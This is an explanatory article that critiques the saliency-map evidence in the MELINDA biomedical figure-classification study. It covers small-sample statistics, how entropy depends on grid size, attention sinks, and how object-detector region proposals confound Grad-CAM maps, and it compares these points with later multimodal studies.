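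The item that the joint model got wrong is more direct evidence against the reading, because both unimodal models focused closer to the ideal areas than the joint model did. The text-only model also picked up the "(a)" that identifies the panel. Wu and colleagues suspect that the object detector's region proposals drew the joint model to the wrong part of the figure.

Another possible explanation is the caption. It appears to be about two yeast proteins, Cut12 and Plo1, and its opening sentence names both immunoprecipitation and the two-hybrid assay, in which yeast cells grow only if two proteins bind. Panel (a) shows yeast on plates, but the caption's closing words are about blots and antibodies. A model that gave those words too much weight could choose the wrong method regardless of how it used the image. One could test the two explanations separately by deleting the closing words and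 rerunning the model, then restoring them and rerunning it without the proposals.

Three items chosen by outcome cannot represent the test set. SciBERT got about 503 of the 578 coarse interaction labels right and VL-BERT about 520, so both must have been right on at least 445 items, or 77%. Only one of the figure's three examples is such an item, and none shows both models failing. The appendix has more examples, including some for the coarse participant labels, where every prediction shown is correct. Wu and colleagues report similar trends in these examples. They judged dispersion by eye and did not calculate a measure of it, such as entropy, for any map.

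### The count on 20 test items

The appendix also contains the study's only count of where the image maps peak. Wu and colleagues randomly drew 20 test-set items and checked whether each model attended to the correct panel. The joint model did so on 13 items (65%) and the image-only model on 9 (45%).

With so few items, both percentages are very uncertain. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval. For an observed share p among n items, its limits are:

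[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Setting z to 1.96 gives a 95% interval. For the joint model, with p = 0.65 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 43% to 82%. For the image-only model, it runs from about 26% to 66%. The intervals overlap by more than 20 percentage points.

Comparing intervals is a crude test when both models were tested on the same 20 items, because some figures may have been easy for both. A paired test uses only the items on which one model succeeded and the other failed. If there were no real difference between the models, either would be equally likely to be the one that succeeded on each of these items. The paper doesn't report how the models' successes overlapped, but the totals of 13 and 9 allow only eight possibilities. In all of them, the joint model succeeded alone on four more items than the image-only model did. The table shows the two extremes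 and an intermediate case, which is close to what would be expected if the two models' successes were unrelated.

| Only the joint model correct | Only the image-only model correct | Both correct | Neither correct | Exact two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 9 | 7 | 0.125 |
| 7 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 0.34 |
| 11 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0.48 |

The first row is the most favourable to the joint model. Even there, models with no real difference would produce a gap this large in one sample out of eight, because four coin tosses all land on the same side with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125. That is above the usual significance threshold of one in twenty.

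The joint model may well find the right panel more often, since it has the caption, but the count is too small to show it. If the middle row is typical, a study would need about 100 items for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, and the test set has 578.

The paper also has no rule for deciding when a model "attended on" a panel, although a map gives every panel some score. It could mean that the highest point lies in the panel, or that most of the total score does. Wu and colleagues made the judgements themselves, and they mention no second rater or attempt to hide which map came from which model. A spot placed at random on a figure with four equal panels would land on the right one a quarter of the time, but the rate changes with the number of panels, so a score of 45% could be well above chance or no better than chance, depending on the figures.

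Wu and colleagues remark that the gap of 20 percentage points roughly matches the gap in accuracy on the coarse labels. VL-BERT leads ResNet-101 by 19.7 points on the coarse interaction labels, but by about 14 on the coarse participant labels. Given the intervals above, the rough match could easily be an accident. On the coarse interaction labels, each model's accuracy is also about 25 points higher than the share of sampled items on which its maps found the correct panel (70% against 45% for ResNet-101, and 90% against 65% for VL-BERT). Both models apparently often give the right answer while their maps miss the correct panel. For ResNet-101, this is unsurprising, because one label covers 64% of the test set.

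### Which words the models attended to

The word analysis covers the whole test set. Wu and colleagues used SmoothGrad to find the 20 highest-scoring tokens in each caption, then counted how often each token appeared in the top 20. They did this for SciBERT and VL-BERT and for each label set, and kept the 30 tokens with the highest counts.

They expected a model that reads captions for relevant evidence to attend to different words when the question changes. To measure the change, they compared each token's frequency under the participant labels with its frequency under the interaction labels:

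shift = (1/N) × Σ |fᵢ(participant) − fᵢ(interaction)| / fᵢ(participant)

Here fᵢ is how often token i appears among the highest-scoring tokens, and N is the number of tokens in the comparison. If "antibody" appeared among them 200 times under the participant labels and 260 times under the interaction labels, it would contribute 60/200, or 30%.

| Labels | Text-only model (SciBERT) | Joint model (VL-BERT) | Difference |
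|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 21.8% | 33.4% | 11.6 points |
| Fine | 28.1% | 30.2% | 2.1 points |

On the coarse labels, the attended words of the joint model, VL-BERT, change considerably more with the question than SciBERT's do. On the fine labels, the difference nearly disappears. Wu and colleagues suppose this is because the fine labels are much harder for both models. But the difference in attended words shrinks even though VL-BERT's lead in accuracy over SciBERT is larger on the fine interaction labels than on the coarse ones.

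The formula divides by the participant frequency, so a rise from 200 to 260 counts as 30%, but a fall from 260 to 200 counts as only 23%. Rare tokens can dominate the average, because a token that goes from 10 to 20 contributes 100%. Since every change counts as positive, random fluctuations add up instead of cancelling.

The last point matters because the researchers trained a separate copy of each model for each label set. Two copies of SciBERT trained on the same labels with different random seeds would also show some shift, and nobody knows whether it would be 2% or 20%. Without this retraining baseline, we can't tell how much of the 33.4% shift comes from the change of labels and how much from random variation in training.

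The training settings may also have widened the gap. VL-BERT's initial learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, was 35 times SciBERT's, and VL-BERT went through the training data 20 times, compared with four for SciBERT. Copies of VL-BERT trained on different labels therefore had more opportunity to diverge, and might have ended up with different word lists even if they had never received an image.

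A larger shift isn't necessarily an improvement. Wu and colleagues give "interaction" as an example of a label-specific word that the joint model favours under the coarse interaction labels. The word matches the name of the label set, but every record in IntAct concerns a molecular interaction, so the word does little to distinguish affinity chromatography from the other 14 methods.

### What else differs between the models

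The comparison would isolate the effect of combining image and text if the models differed in nothing else. They differ in almost everything.

| | ResNet-101 | SciBERT | VL-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | figure | caption | figure and caption |
| Architecture | convolutional network | transformer | transformer with an object detector |
| Starting point | photographs | scientific text | SciBERT's weights for text, and a detector for everyday objects |
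| Region proposals | no | no | yes |
| Parameters | 44.5 million | 109.9 million | 155.6 million |
| Initial learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000002 | 0.00007 |
| Passes through the training data | 20 | 4 | 20 |

The detector is probably the most important of these differences for the image maps, because its boxes alone could produce compact bright spots. Wu and colleagues explicitly state that their image-only model uses no region proposals. The paper doesn't specify which layer of VL-BERT supplied the Grad-CAM maps, so the procedure may also differ between the two columns of pictures.

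The caption maps allow a fairer comparison because SciBERT and VL-BERT are both transformers and started from the same text weights. But VL-BERT is about 1.4 times as large and had a very different training schedule. The researchers also gave every version of VL-BERT, but only some versions of SciBERT, extra training in filling in missing words in MELINDA's captions. They don't report which version produced the maps.

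The study's naive late fusion model would allow a cleaner test, but the paper has no maps for it. The model uses ResNet-101 and SciBERT as its encoders and has no detector, so Grad-CAM could be applied to the same layer of the same kind of network in both the image-only and fusion models. Any difference in the maps would then be much easier to attribute to the caption. However, the test would answer a narrower question, because late fusion combines the inputs only after ResNet-101 has finished processing the image.

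### Later studies

No later study appears to have trained current image-only, text-only and joint models on one task and shown saliency maps of both inputs side by side, as the MELINDA study did. Researchers have since used the MELINDA dataset mainly as a benchmark. *Multi-Modal Masked Autoencoders for Medical Vision-and-Language Pre-Training* (2022) and *Align, Reason and Learn* (2022) used it to measure the accuracy of new medical models, and *Unified Multi-modal Diagnostic Framework with Reconstruction Pre-training and Heterogeneity-combat Tuning* (2024) included it among its test datasets.

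Some recent medical studies share parts of the design. *Guided Co-Attention with Adaptive Gating for Multimodal Medical Data Fusion* (2026) compares the same three kinds of model on chest X-rays and text describing their findings. The image-only model reached 70.46% accuracy, the text-only model 95.26% and the joint model 96.05%. As in MELINDA, the text-only model was nearly as accurate as the joint model.

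*Fusion is not one-size-fits-all* (2026) compares saliency maps from an image-only model with those from a model that also receives health records. When predicting deaths from blood clots in the lungs, the image-only model mostly highlighted the structure of the lung arteries, while the joint model highlighted the clots. The researchers take this as a sign that the records guide the model towards relevant anatomy, but caution that saliency maps don't establish causality.

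*Multimodal fusion of pathology and radiology foundation models*, a study of brain tumours, found the opposite of what Wu and colleagues describe. The unimodal models often focused on isolated patches, while the multimodal model spread its attention over the same key areas and their surroundings. The two inputs were tissue slides and MRI scans, with no text, so this doesn't directly contradict the MELINDA result, but it shows that adding a second input doesn't always make a model's maps more concentrated.

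The best-controlled successor, *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026), addresses a related question. Kibria and Lafond trained one of two identical vision transformers on the species labels of bird photographs and the other on written descriptions of the birds. They then trained both to classify the species, and repeated the procedure with three random seeds. In one kind of map, 61% of the total score fell on the background for the model trained on descriptions, compared with 69% for the model trained on labels. The model trained on descriptions was slightly less accurate, at 84.7% against 85.7%.

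Rajaraman, Marini and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Learning with Privileged Report Supervision for Generalizable Tuberculosis Detection*, use a similar design for chest X-rays. They train the same convolutional network with and without clinical text and compare its Grad-CAM maps with boxes that experts drew around signs of disease. These two studies remove most of the differences in the table above, including the detector. But all their models receive only images at test time, so the studies measure how training with text changes an image model, not how a joint model uses a caption it receives as input.

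## Reading dispersed and focused maps

Wu and colleagues judged by eye that the joint model's maps were more concentrated. Others could check that judgement with a number, usually entropy, which measures how evenly a map's total saliency is divided among its parts. But the common version of entropy depends on how finely a model divides the image, and many things besides better evidence can lower it.

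### Entropy and the size of the grid

To calculate a map's entropy, a researcher first deals with any negative scores, usually by setting them to zero, and then divides every score by the total. The n cells of the map now have shares p₁ to pₙ that add up to one, and the entropy is:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

*DICA* (2026), which uses entropy to follow how a model's attention narrows, gives the two limits. H is 0 if one cell has the whole total, and ln n if every cell has the same share. Two other measures follow from H:

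normalised entropy = H / ln n

effective fraction = exp(H) / n

Normalised entropy runs from 0 to 1. The effective number of cells is exp(H). If a map gives equal weight to four cells and none to the rest, exp(H) is 4. The effective fraction is exp(H) divided by the total number of cells in the grid.

Suppose an image-only model produces a saliency map on a 7×7 grid, with equal weight on 4 of the 49 cells. A joint model divides the same image into a 24×24 grid of patches, and its map puts equal weight on the same area, which covers about 47 of the 576 patches.

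| Grid | Cells with weight | H | Normalised entropy | Effective fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 4 of 49 | 1.39 | 0.36 | 8% |
| 24×24 | 47 of 576 | 3.85 | 0.61 | 8% |

By normalised entropy, the joint model looks far more dispersed, although the two maps highlight the same part of the picture. The reason is clear if we write one measure in terms of the other:

normalised entropy = 1 + ln(effective fraction) / ln n

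If a map is spread evenly over a fixed share f of an image, its normalised entropy is 1 + ln f / ln n, which approaches 1 as the number of grid cells n increases. Comparing models with different grids therefore requires a measure that doesn't depend on the grid, such as the effective fraction.

The effective fraction can't go below one cell, which is 2% of the image on the 7×7 grid and 0.2% on the finer grid. If the evidence is a single thin band in a blot, only the finer map can be that narrow. Before comparing the maps, it's safer to average the finer one down to the coarser grid than to enlarge the coarser one, which adds blur. When Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) enlarged maps of 8×8 cells and fewer to 14×14 in *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*, the peaks spread into neighbouring cells. For a model that uses an object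 detector, the researcher also has to spread each box's score over its pixels, because otherwise a box around a whole panel counts the same as a box around one letter.

None of these measures accounts for position. Eight bright patches side by side on one blot have the same entropy as eight bright patches spread over four panels, though most people would call only the second map scattered. In *Beyond the Global Scores*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) designed a measure that does. They keep the top 10% of patches, join those that touch into blobs, and discard the smallest blobs. The dispersion score is (1 − m) × Ĥ, where m is the share of attention in the remaining blobs and Ĥ is the normalised entropy of the attention outside the top 10%. A map gets a low score if most of its attention lies in a few solid blobs.

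### Focus without better evidence

The usual rescaling of colours can make a nearly flat map look focused. If the four cells of the 7×7 map score 1.1 and all the others score 1, the effective fraction is above 99.9%, but the picture is identical to the one where those four cells held all the saliency.

Some patches also score highly whatever the image shows. In *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026) compared the attention maps of four vision transformers: DeiT III, trained on class labels; CLIP, trained on images paired with text; DINOv2, trained on images alone; and a modified DINOv2. They averaged each model's maps over the validation photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Averaging should remove whatever is specific to one photograph and leave a smooth bright area near the centre, where photographers tend to put their subject. Isolated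 bright patches remained in the averaged maps for DeiT III, CLIP and the ordinary DINOv2.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) had already described these artefact patches and found that their tokens have unusually large values. The remedy is to give the network a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) explains that the network can use registers for internal computation instead of using image patches. The modified DINOv2 has registers, and its average maps were clean.

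The artefacts also affect how closely a map matches the object. Nozawa and colleagues turned each map into an outline by keeping the patches above the map's average score, then measured its overlap with the object's true outline. The overlap was 38% for DeiT III, 47% for CLIP, 52% for DINOv2 and 54% for DINOv2 with registers. The models also differ in their training, so artefacts account for only part of the gap between DeiT III and the others.

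A joint model can have bright spots that its vision encoder lacks. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that the language model gives little attention to the encoder's artefact patches and concentrates it on a different small set of image tokens. An image-only model and a joint model built on the same encoder may therefore show bright spots in different places, none of them related to the question.

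Attention sinks are tokens that draw attention regardless of their content. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) looked for them in ten joint models, using questions about small objects in large photographs. They counted an image token as a sink if it received at least 100 times an equal share of the attention and lay outside the box around the object the question was about. In seven of the ten models, sinks received 24% to 81% of the attention on the image in the layer where they were strongest.

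Sinks can greatly lower entropy. In Pixtral-12B, about one sink per image holds 76% of the attention. Suppose one patch on a 24×24 grid holds three quarters of the attention and the other 575 patches share the rest equally. The effective fraction is then about 1.5%, which suggests an extremely focused map, even though attention is uniform across the other patches.

The number of sinks in a model depends largely on its language model. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder but use different language models, and sinks receive 2% of the image attention in the first and 24% in the second. Zhang and colleagues traced this to how transformers compute attention. Each token has a list of numbers called a key, and other tokens attend to it according to how well its key matches their own lists, called queries. Language models already have a sink among their text tokens, and an image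 token becomes a sink when its key points in the same direction as that sink's key.

The researchers then removed this component from the sinks' keys. In the four models that have sinks and whose layers can all attend to the entire input, accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, but the maps changed much more. The most-attended patch had never fallen on the object in question before the edit, and afterwards it did so in 16% to 72% of the images, depending on the model. The object had gained no attention. It ranked first only because the sinks' share had gone back to the text sink. The sinks mattered little to the answers because they pass on almost no content. They held 29% to 77% of the image attention in their strongest layer but supplied only 3% to 16% of what attention added to the model's computation.

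The three Gemma-4 models are an exception. In most of their layers, a token can attend only to a limited stretch of the input before it, so the question tokens can't attend to the text sink, and some image tokens act as sinks instead. These image tokens do pass on content, and removing them changed the output. A researcher who deletes every suspicious bright spot may therefore delete something the model uses.

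How focused a map looks also depends on the layer it comes from. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing by Contrastive Attention*, found that attention entropy falls steadily from the first layers to the last. According to *SAGE* (2026), the early and late layers of a joint model tend to attend to the same image regions whatever the prompt, while attention in the middle layers changes with it. If both patterns hold in one model, its most focused map comes from a late layer, where attention depends little on the prompt.

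Choosing a head raises a similar problem. Averaging maps can only make them more spread out or leave the spread unchanged, so a single head usually looks more focused than the average of all heads. Nozawa and colleagues trained one DINOv2 model in the ordinary way and another with extra objectives that encourage heads to focus on particular regions. Converted to effective fractions, their entropies give:

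| Model | Typical single head | Average of all heads |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DINOv2 | 54% | 68% |
| DINOv2 trained to focus | 27% | 64% |

Comparing single heads makes the second model look twice as focused, but comparing the averages shows almost no difference. *Entropy-Gradient Grounding* (2026) points out that a clear attention map usually requires hand-picked layers or heads, and that the resulting map may reflect how the model routes information internally rather than the evidence behind its output.

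Even the wording of the prompt changes how spread out a model's attention is. Ge and colleagues compared the same model's attention under specific questions and under an instruction to write a general description of the image. They report how far each was from uniform attention, which converts directly into an effective fraction of about 86% for the general instruction and 44% for specific questions.

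### When a dispersed map is right

Evidence can be spread over an entire image. When a radiologist writes that a chest X-ray shows no effusion, meaning no fluid around the lungs, the evidence is that nothing abnormal appears on either side. McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2022) note in *That's the Wrong Lung!* that the boxes people draw for such sentences commonly cover both lungs. A saliency map focused on one small spot would be wrong for a sentence like this.

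Texture is another example. If the grain of a microscope image identifies the technique, every patch shows that grain about equally well. An accurate map would be almost flat, and covering any single patch would hardly change the model's answer.

Scientific figures often have several relevant panels. A binding experiment may need one panel for the blot, another for a control and a third for a graph of the measured bands. The image-only model in the MELINDA study also benefits from using all the panels, because its input doesn't indicate which one the label refers to. If three panels show immunoprecipitation and one shows cells under a microscope, the best prediction is the method shown in most of the figure. A model that concentrated on one panel without that information would have a more focused map but probably lower accuracy.

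Dallain and colleagues tested whether a focused map means that a model needs less of the image. They used DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, and revealed each photograph in small blocks, starting with the most-attended area, until a classifier named the object correctly. They expected the classifier to need fewer blocks when the map was focused (low-entropy). There was a slight tendency this way, with many exceptions. In some photographs with focused maps, the first block contained the whole object and the classifier still failed, perhaps because it needed the surroundings. In others, the map was widely dispersed and a few blocks were enough. They concluded that entropy doesn't reliably predict how much of an image the model needs.

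### A test on chest X-rays

In the X-ray study, McInerney and colleagues directly tested whether GLoRIA, a model trained to match chest X-rays with sentences from radiology reports, highlights the right place in the image. GLoRIA divides the X-ray into a 19×19 grid and computes an attention map over the cells for each word of a sentence. The researchers averaged the words' maps and compared the result with 1,000 X-rays on which people had linked sentences to boxes around parts of the body.

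The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random pixel inside the boxes scores higher than a random pixel outside them. Chance is 50%. GLoRIA reached 69%, and 65% on sentences about only one lung.

Those scores hardly depended on the sentence. Swapping "left" and "right" in the text should have moved the model's attention to the other lung and reduced its overlap with the original boxes, but the drop was negligible. Replacing the sentence with a random one from another report also made almost no difference. Only replacing the boxes with those of another patient lowered the score. GLoRIA had apparently learned which parts of an X-ray tend to matter and highlighted them regardless of the text. Because the lungs fill most of a chest X-ray, this approach scores fairly well.

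One radiologist also rated the maps for 50 cases on a scale from 1 to 5. GLoRIA scored 3.1 for covering the relevant area, 1.8 for leaving out irrelevant areas and 1.7 for how intuitive the map was. The released model was trained on a different collection of X-rays, so McInerney and colleagues retrained it on X-rays from the same source as the test and tried several changes. The effective fractions in the table come from the entropies they report.

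| Version | Entropy | Effective fraction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLoRIA as released | 5.828 | 94% | 69.1 |
| Retrained | 5.857 | 97% | 55.8 |
| Retrained on abnormal findings only | 5.803 | 92% | 55.9 |
| Retrained with an option to ignore the image | 5.849 | 96% | 57.0 |
| Retrained, then tuned on 30 examples with boxes | 5.677 | 81% | 63.9 |
| Retrained on random sentences | 5.889 | 100% | 38.9 |

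All the maps are extremely diffuse, even if their colours suggest otherwise. AUROC doesn't measure this because it uses only the order of the scores, not the size of the differences between cells. Ranking the versions by focus also gives a different order from ranking them by how accurately they locate the marked areas. The version trained on abnormal findings produces more focused maps than the released model but is much worse at finding those areas.

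Among the retrained versions, the one that could ignore the image produced the maps the radiologist found most intuitive and precise, although the version tuned on boxes produced considerably more focused maps. The first version's actual lead may be larger, because its map disappeared from the screen when it ignored the image almost completely, and the radiologist tended to give it the lowest score in those cases.

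Many of the models also tended to highlight the edges or corners of the X-ray when they were wrong. McInerney and colleagues suspect that the models attend to a region that is the same in nearly every image. A map may therefore be quite focused but highlight a corner that contains no evidence about the patient.

GLoRIA matches sentences to images, while VL-BERT classifies experiments, so VL-BERT doesn't necessarily share GLoRIA's faults. The swap test would work for VL-BERT too. A researcher could give it the p115 figure with a caption for a different panel and see whether the bright area moves.

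### Sharp maps and human gaze

People's eyes settle on small parts of a picture, so a focused map can seem more human. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) recorded where 49 students looked in 200 photographs. Some students described the whole scene, and others described what a person in the photograph was paying attention to. On a 14×14 grid, their gaze had a normalised entropy of 0.62 in the first task and 0.55 in the second, equivalent to gaze spread evenly over about 26 and 18 of the 196 patches.

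Among the four captioning models the researchers trained, those with more diffuse maps came closer to human gaze. The researchers also tested two large public models, Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B. Molmo's maps were the most concentrated of all, and they also closely resembled human gaze. Their agreement with human gaze was 94% of the agreement between two students when the task was to describe the scene, and 86% in the other task. This looks like good support for reading focus as a sign of good evidence.

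But Molmo's maps were also the most edge-like. Christian and colleagues compared every model's maps with the output of a simple filter that marks abrupt changes in brightness. The correlation was 0.38 and 0.45 for Molmo in the two tasks, between 0.04 and 0.29 for the four captioning models, and at most 0.06 for Qwen3.5. The filter uses no knowledge of people or scenes, yet it reached 80% and 67% of the agreement between students. A large part of Molmo's resemblance to human gaze could therefore come from edges, which also attract the eye. Brain scans from another experiment fit this explanation. Molmo's maps predicted activity in the early visual cortex, which responds to fine detail, better than any other model's maps did.

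The comparison between the two public models was also uneven. For these photographs, Molmo's attention comes on a 28×28 grid and Qwen3.5's on an 8×8 grid, so Molmo's maps could be much sharper. For each model, Christian and colleagues used the head that best matched human gaze, chosen from 784 heads in Molmo and 128 in Qwen3.5.

In a biomedical figure, the strongest edges are those of axes, panel borders, letters and the bands of a blot. A saliency map that followed edges would be sharp and would often overlap with something an expert considers relevant, even if the model had not identified which panel the question was about.

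### What a reader can infer from dispersion

Within a single model, more dispersed attention is associated with less accurate answers. Ge and colleagues grouped questions about images by attention entropy and found that accuracy fell from about 76% to 65% as entropy rose from 5.1 to 6.8. However, entropy also rose with the amount of texture and colour in the image, and busy images may be harder. The researchers didn't normalise the entropy, so images with more tokens could also get higher values. They showed that masking the background and enlarging the rest improves accuracy, which rose from 39% to 67% for LLaVA-1.5-7B in one test. But enlarging the relevant area helps on its own, so this doesn't isolate the effect of dispersed attention.

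Nguyen and colleagues compared attention maps for individual words in photo descriptions written by three joint models. When a model mentioned a camera that was in the photo, its attention was concentrated on the camera, but when it mentioned a wristwatch that wasn't there, its attention was scattered. A simple classifier that used only the dispersion scores detected invented objects with an F1 score of 0.73 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect. An unusually dispersed map is therefore a reasonable warning that an answer may be wrong, provided the map is compared with others from the same model and sinks have been filtered out.

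These findings don't apply to comparisons between two models. Nozawa and colleagues trained a DINOv2 model to have more focused attention. Its heads were much sharper than the ordinary model's, and it outlined objects better (67% overlap against 64%), but it classified photographs slightly less accurately (81.8% against 82.6%).

A lower effective fraction shows that one model's scores lie on a smaller part of the image than another's, provided that both maps come from the same method and comparable layers, use the same grid and contain no sinks. It doesn't show whether that part is relevant or whether the answer depends on it, and the same limit applies to the more concentrated joint maps in the MELINDA study. If the joint model's map covered 5% of a figure and the image-only model's covered 40%, the sensible next step would be to mask that 5% and see whether the joint model's answer changes.

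## When the most attended area coincides with a region proposal

Wu and colleagues blame the object detector for the joint model's error on the MELINDA example that only the unimodal models got right, because some of the detector's boxes lay where the joint model's saliency map peaked. But some kinds of map can only peak inside a box, whatever the model does, and others would often peak inside one by chance.

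### How boxes become the model's input

Vo explains that after the detector marks its boxes, RoI pooling reduces the features under each one to a fixed size, so a box around a whole panel and a box around one letter each become a single token.

*ViLBERT* (Lu, Batra and colleagues, 2019) averages the features inside each box into one vector and adds the position of the box's corners and the share of the image it covers. Averaging removes most of the information about where things are inside the box. The transformer receives 10 to 36 of these boxes, chosen by the detector's confidence, and one extra token for the whole image.

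VL-BERT, the joint model in the MELINDA maps, takes up to 100 boxes with detector confidence above 0.5. If fewer than ten qualify, Su and colleagues use the ten with the highest confidence. This minimum may matter a lot for biomedical figures, because a detector trained on photographs may assign low confidence to everything in a blot. The model would then receive ten boxes mostly below the threshold. Wu and colleagues adapted the published VL-BERT code but don't report how many boxes their figures produced.

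When a model's image tokens are region proposals, attention from the words to the image can only be divided among those boxes. A map of the attention weights therefore only ranks the boxes, and the most attended area is a region proposal by construction. VL-BERT also attaches a whole-image feature to its words, which brings in information from outside the boxes, but a map of attention to the boxes can't show this.

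The attention map may not rank the boxes correctly. Suppose a model divides its attention equally among 36 boxes, so each gets 2.8%. If the software adds the weights where boxes overlap, a point under 12 boxes gets 33% and a point under one box gets 2.8%. The map then has a strong peak where the detector proposed the most boxes, even though every box has the same weight.

### Why Grad-CAM is different

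The MELINDA image maps come from Grad-CAM, so the argument about attention weights doesn't apply to them directly. Whether a Grad-CAM map is confined to the boxes depends on the layer it is computed from, and Wu and colleagues don't name that layer.

VL-BERT computes a convolutional grid before pooling, and a Grad-CAM map from that grid covers the whole image. Some detectors also apply convolutional layers to each box after pooling. Grad-CAM on one of those layers gives a small, separate map for each box and no values outside the boxes.

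For many joint models, researchers can't make either map without extra work. Kim and colleagues note that researchers commonly compute the region features once and store them, in which case the joint model contains no convolutional layers. VL-BERT does contain them, because Su and colleagues train the detector's feature extractor together with the transformer. Geigle and colleagues call this a notable exception.

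A Grad-CAM map from the whole-image grid can even peak where the model had no access. Suppose the grid has four cells and one channel, and the only box covers the top-left cell. (This ignores VL-BERT's whole-image feature.) The class score can depend only on that cell, so the gradient might be 0.8 there and must be 0 in the other three. The average gradient gives a channel weight of 0.2, which applies to every cell:

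| Cell | In a box? | Gradient | Activation | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | yes | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Top right | no | 0 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Bottom left | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | no | 0 | 2 | 0.4 |

The features of the brightest cell never reached the transformer, so a peak outside every box doesn't prove that the model used evidence from outside the boxes.

Grad-CAM also misses the image's effect on the answer through the choice of boxes. Su and colleagues ran the detector and fixed the boxes before they trained VL-BERT, so no gradient passes through that choice. If a slight change to the figure would make the detector drop a box and thereby change the answer, the map wouldn't show it.

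### The evidence for the MELINDA hypothesis

A detector trained on everyday photographs might well draw a box around a dish of yeast because it resembles a dinner plate, and miss the band an expert would look at in a blot. This hypothesis is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it.

Wu and colleagues drew region proposal boxes on only two examples, both failures of the joint model, one in the main figure and one in the appendix. They drew only the most confident boxes, although the model also received others. They observed that some of the boxes coincided with the most attended areas in the main figure and lay near them in the appendix example. They describe the link between the boxes and the errors as hypothetical.

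Without boxes drawn on the successes, we can't tell whether the map peaks in a box more often when the model fails. VL-BERT got about 58 of the 578 coarse interaction labels wrong and 520 right. Suppose its map peaked in a box on 46 of the 58 failures (79%) and on 411 of the 520 successes (also 79%). The coincidence would then explain nothing about the errors and would not be evidence against the detector.

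The study has other evidence that the detector suits these figures badly, but this evidence concerns what the detector learned, not where it puts its boxes. In one version of training, the joint models had to predict the detector's class labels for hidden regions. ViLBERT got 76.47% of the coarse participant labels right with this task and 78.60% without it, a difference of about 12 test items. For VL-BERT on the coarse interaction labels, the difference was one item. Labels meant for photographs may be poor training material for blots even if every box is well placed.

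### How often a peak lands in a box by chance

If each box covers a share a of the image, and n boxes fall independently of one another, the expected share of the image inside at least one box is:

coverage = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

This is also the probability that a point chosen at random lies in a box.

| Number of boxes | Each covers 2% | Each covers 5% | Each covers 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 23% | 41% |
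| 10 | 18% | 40% | 65% |
| 36 | 52% | 84% | 98% |
| 100 | 87% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If each box covers 5% of the image, the chance that an attention peak falls inside at least one box is 40% with 10 boxes and 99% with 100, which are VL-BERT's limits. With ViLBERT's maximum of 36 boxes, the chance is 84%. A peak inside a box is therefore barely informative when a researcher draws all the boxes.

Drawing only the five most confident boxes makes a coincidence more informative, since the probability of one by chance falls to 23%. That figure treats the bright area as a point. If the area is a square covering 1% of the image and each box is a square covering 5%, the probability that it touches at least one of the five boxes by chance is about 42%, ignoring the edges of the image. Counting nearby boxes as well raises the probability further.

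Detectors often propose several boxes for the same object, so real boxes aren't independent and cover less of the image than the formula suggests. The boxes also fall outside blank margins, as saliency peaks usually do, which makes coincidences more frequent. The best way to find the chance level is to lay the boxes from one figure over the saliency map from another and count how often the peak falls inside a box. A higher rate when the boxes and map come from the same figure would then need an explanation.

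### A common cause

Even if the boxes and the most attended areas overlap more often than they would by chance, that doesn't show that the boxes caused the model to attend there. The detector and the classifier may both respond to the strong edges and high contrast of biomedical figures, so the two could coincide even if neither influenced the other.

In a detector-based model, the proposed boxes and a Grad-CAM map can come from the same grid of activations. A group of cells with very large activations can then both lead the detector to propose a box and brighten the map.

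ResNet-101, the image-only model in the MELINDA study, used no region proposals, so it can serve as a baseline. A researcher could lay VL-BERT's boxes over ResNet-101's maps and count how often the maps' peaks fall inside a box. If the rate is the same as for VL-BERT's own maps, VL-BERT's use of proposals isn't needed to explain why its peaks fall inside them. This check requires no new training, only the existing models and the 578 test items.

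### More boxes and altered questions

Sikarwar and Kreiman (2022), in *On the Efficacy of Co-Attention Transformer Layers in Visual Question Answering*, changed the number of boxes and measured the attention maps and the answers. They used ViLBERT, which has six layers where the text and image streams exchange information. For each of these layers, they averaged the attention from the question's words to the boxes over all heads and words, then overlaid the result on the image.

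Sikarwar and Kreiman compared the maps with human ones from *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016), which recorded the parts of a blurred photograph that people sharpened to answer a question. They reduced both kinds of map to a 14×14 grid and calculated the rank correlation for 1,374 question-image pairs.

| Question | Boxes | Accuracy | Similarity to human maps |
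|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36 | 76.57% | rises up to the fourth layer, then stays level |
| Original | 72 | 79.39% | somewhat higher in layers 3 to 6 |
| Original | 108 | 80.83% | higher again in layers 3 to 6 |
| Words shuffled | 36 | 60.2% | almost unchanged |
| Taken from another image | 36 | 10.8% | much lower in layers 3 to 6, but well above chance |

Tripling the number of boxes from 36 raised accuracy by 4.3 points, so the original 36 had apparently left out something useful. Sikarwar and Kreiman call the proposals a bottleneck and show examples where the model could not attend to the relevant area until it had more boxes. The size of the effect varies between models. In a preliminary experiment for *VisualBERT* (2019), a single-stream joint model, increasing the number of boxes from 9 to 36 added 1.9 points, but increasing it from 36 to 144 raised accuracy only from 66.7% to 67.4%.

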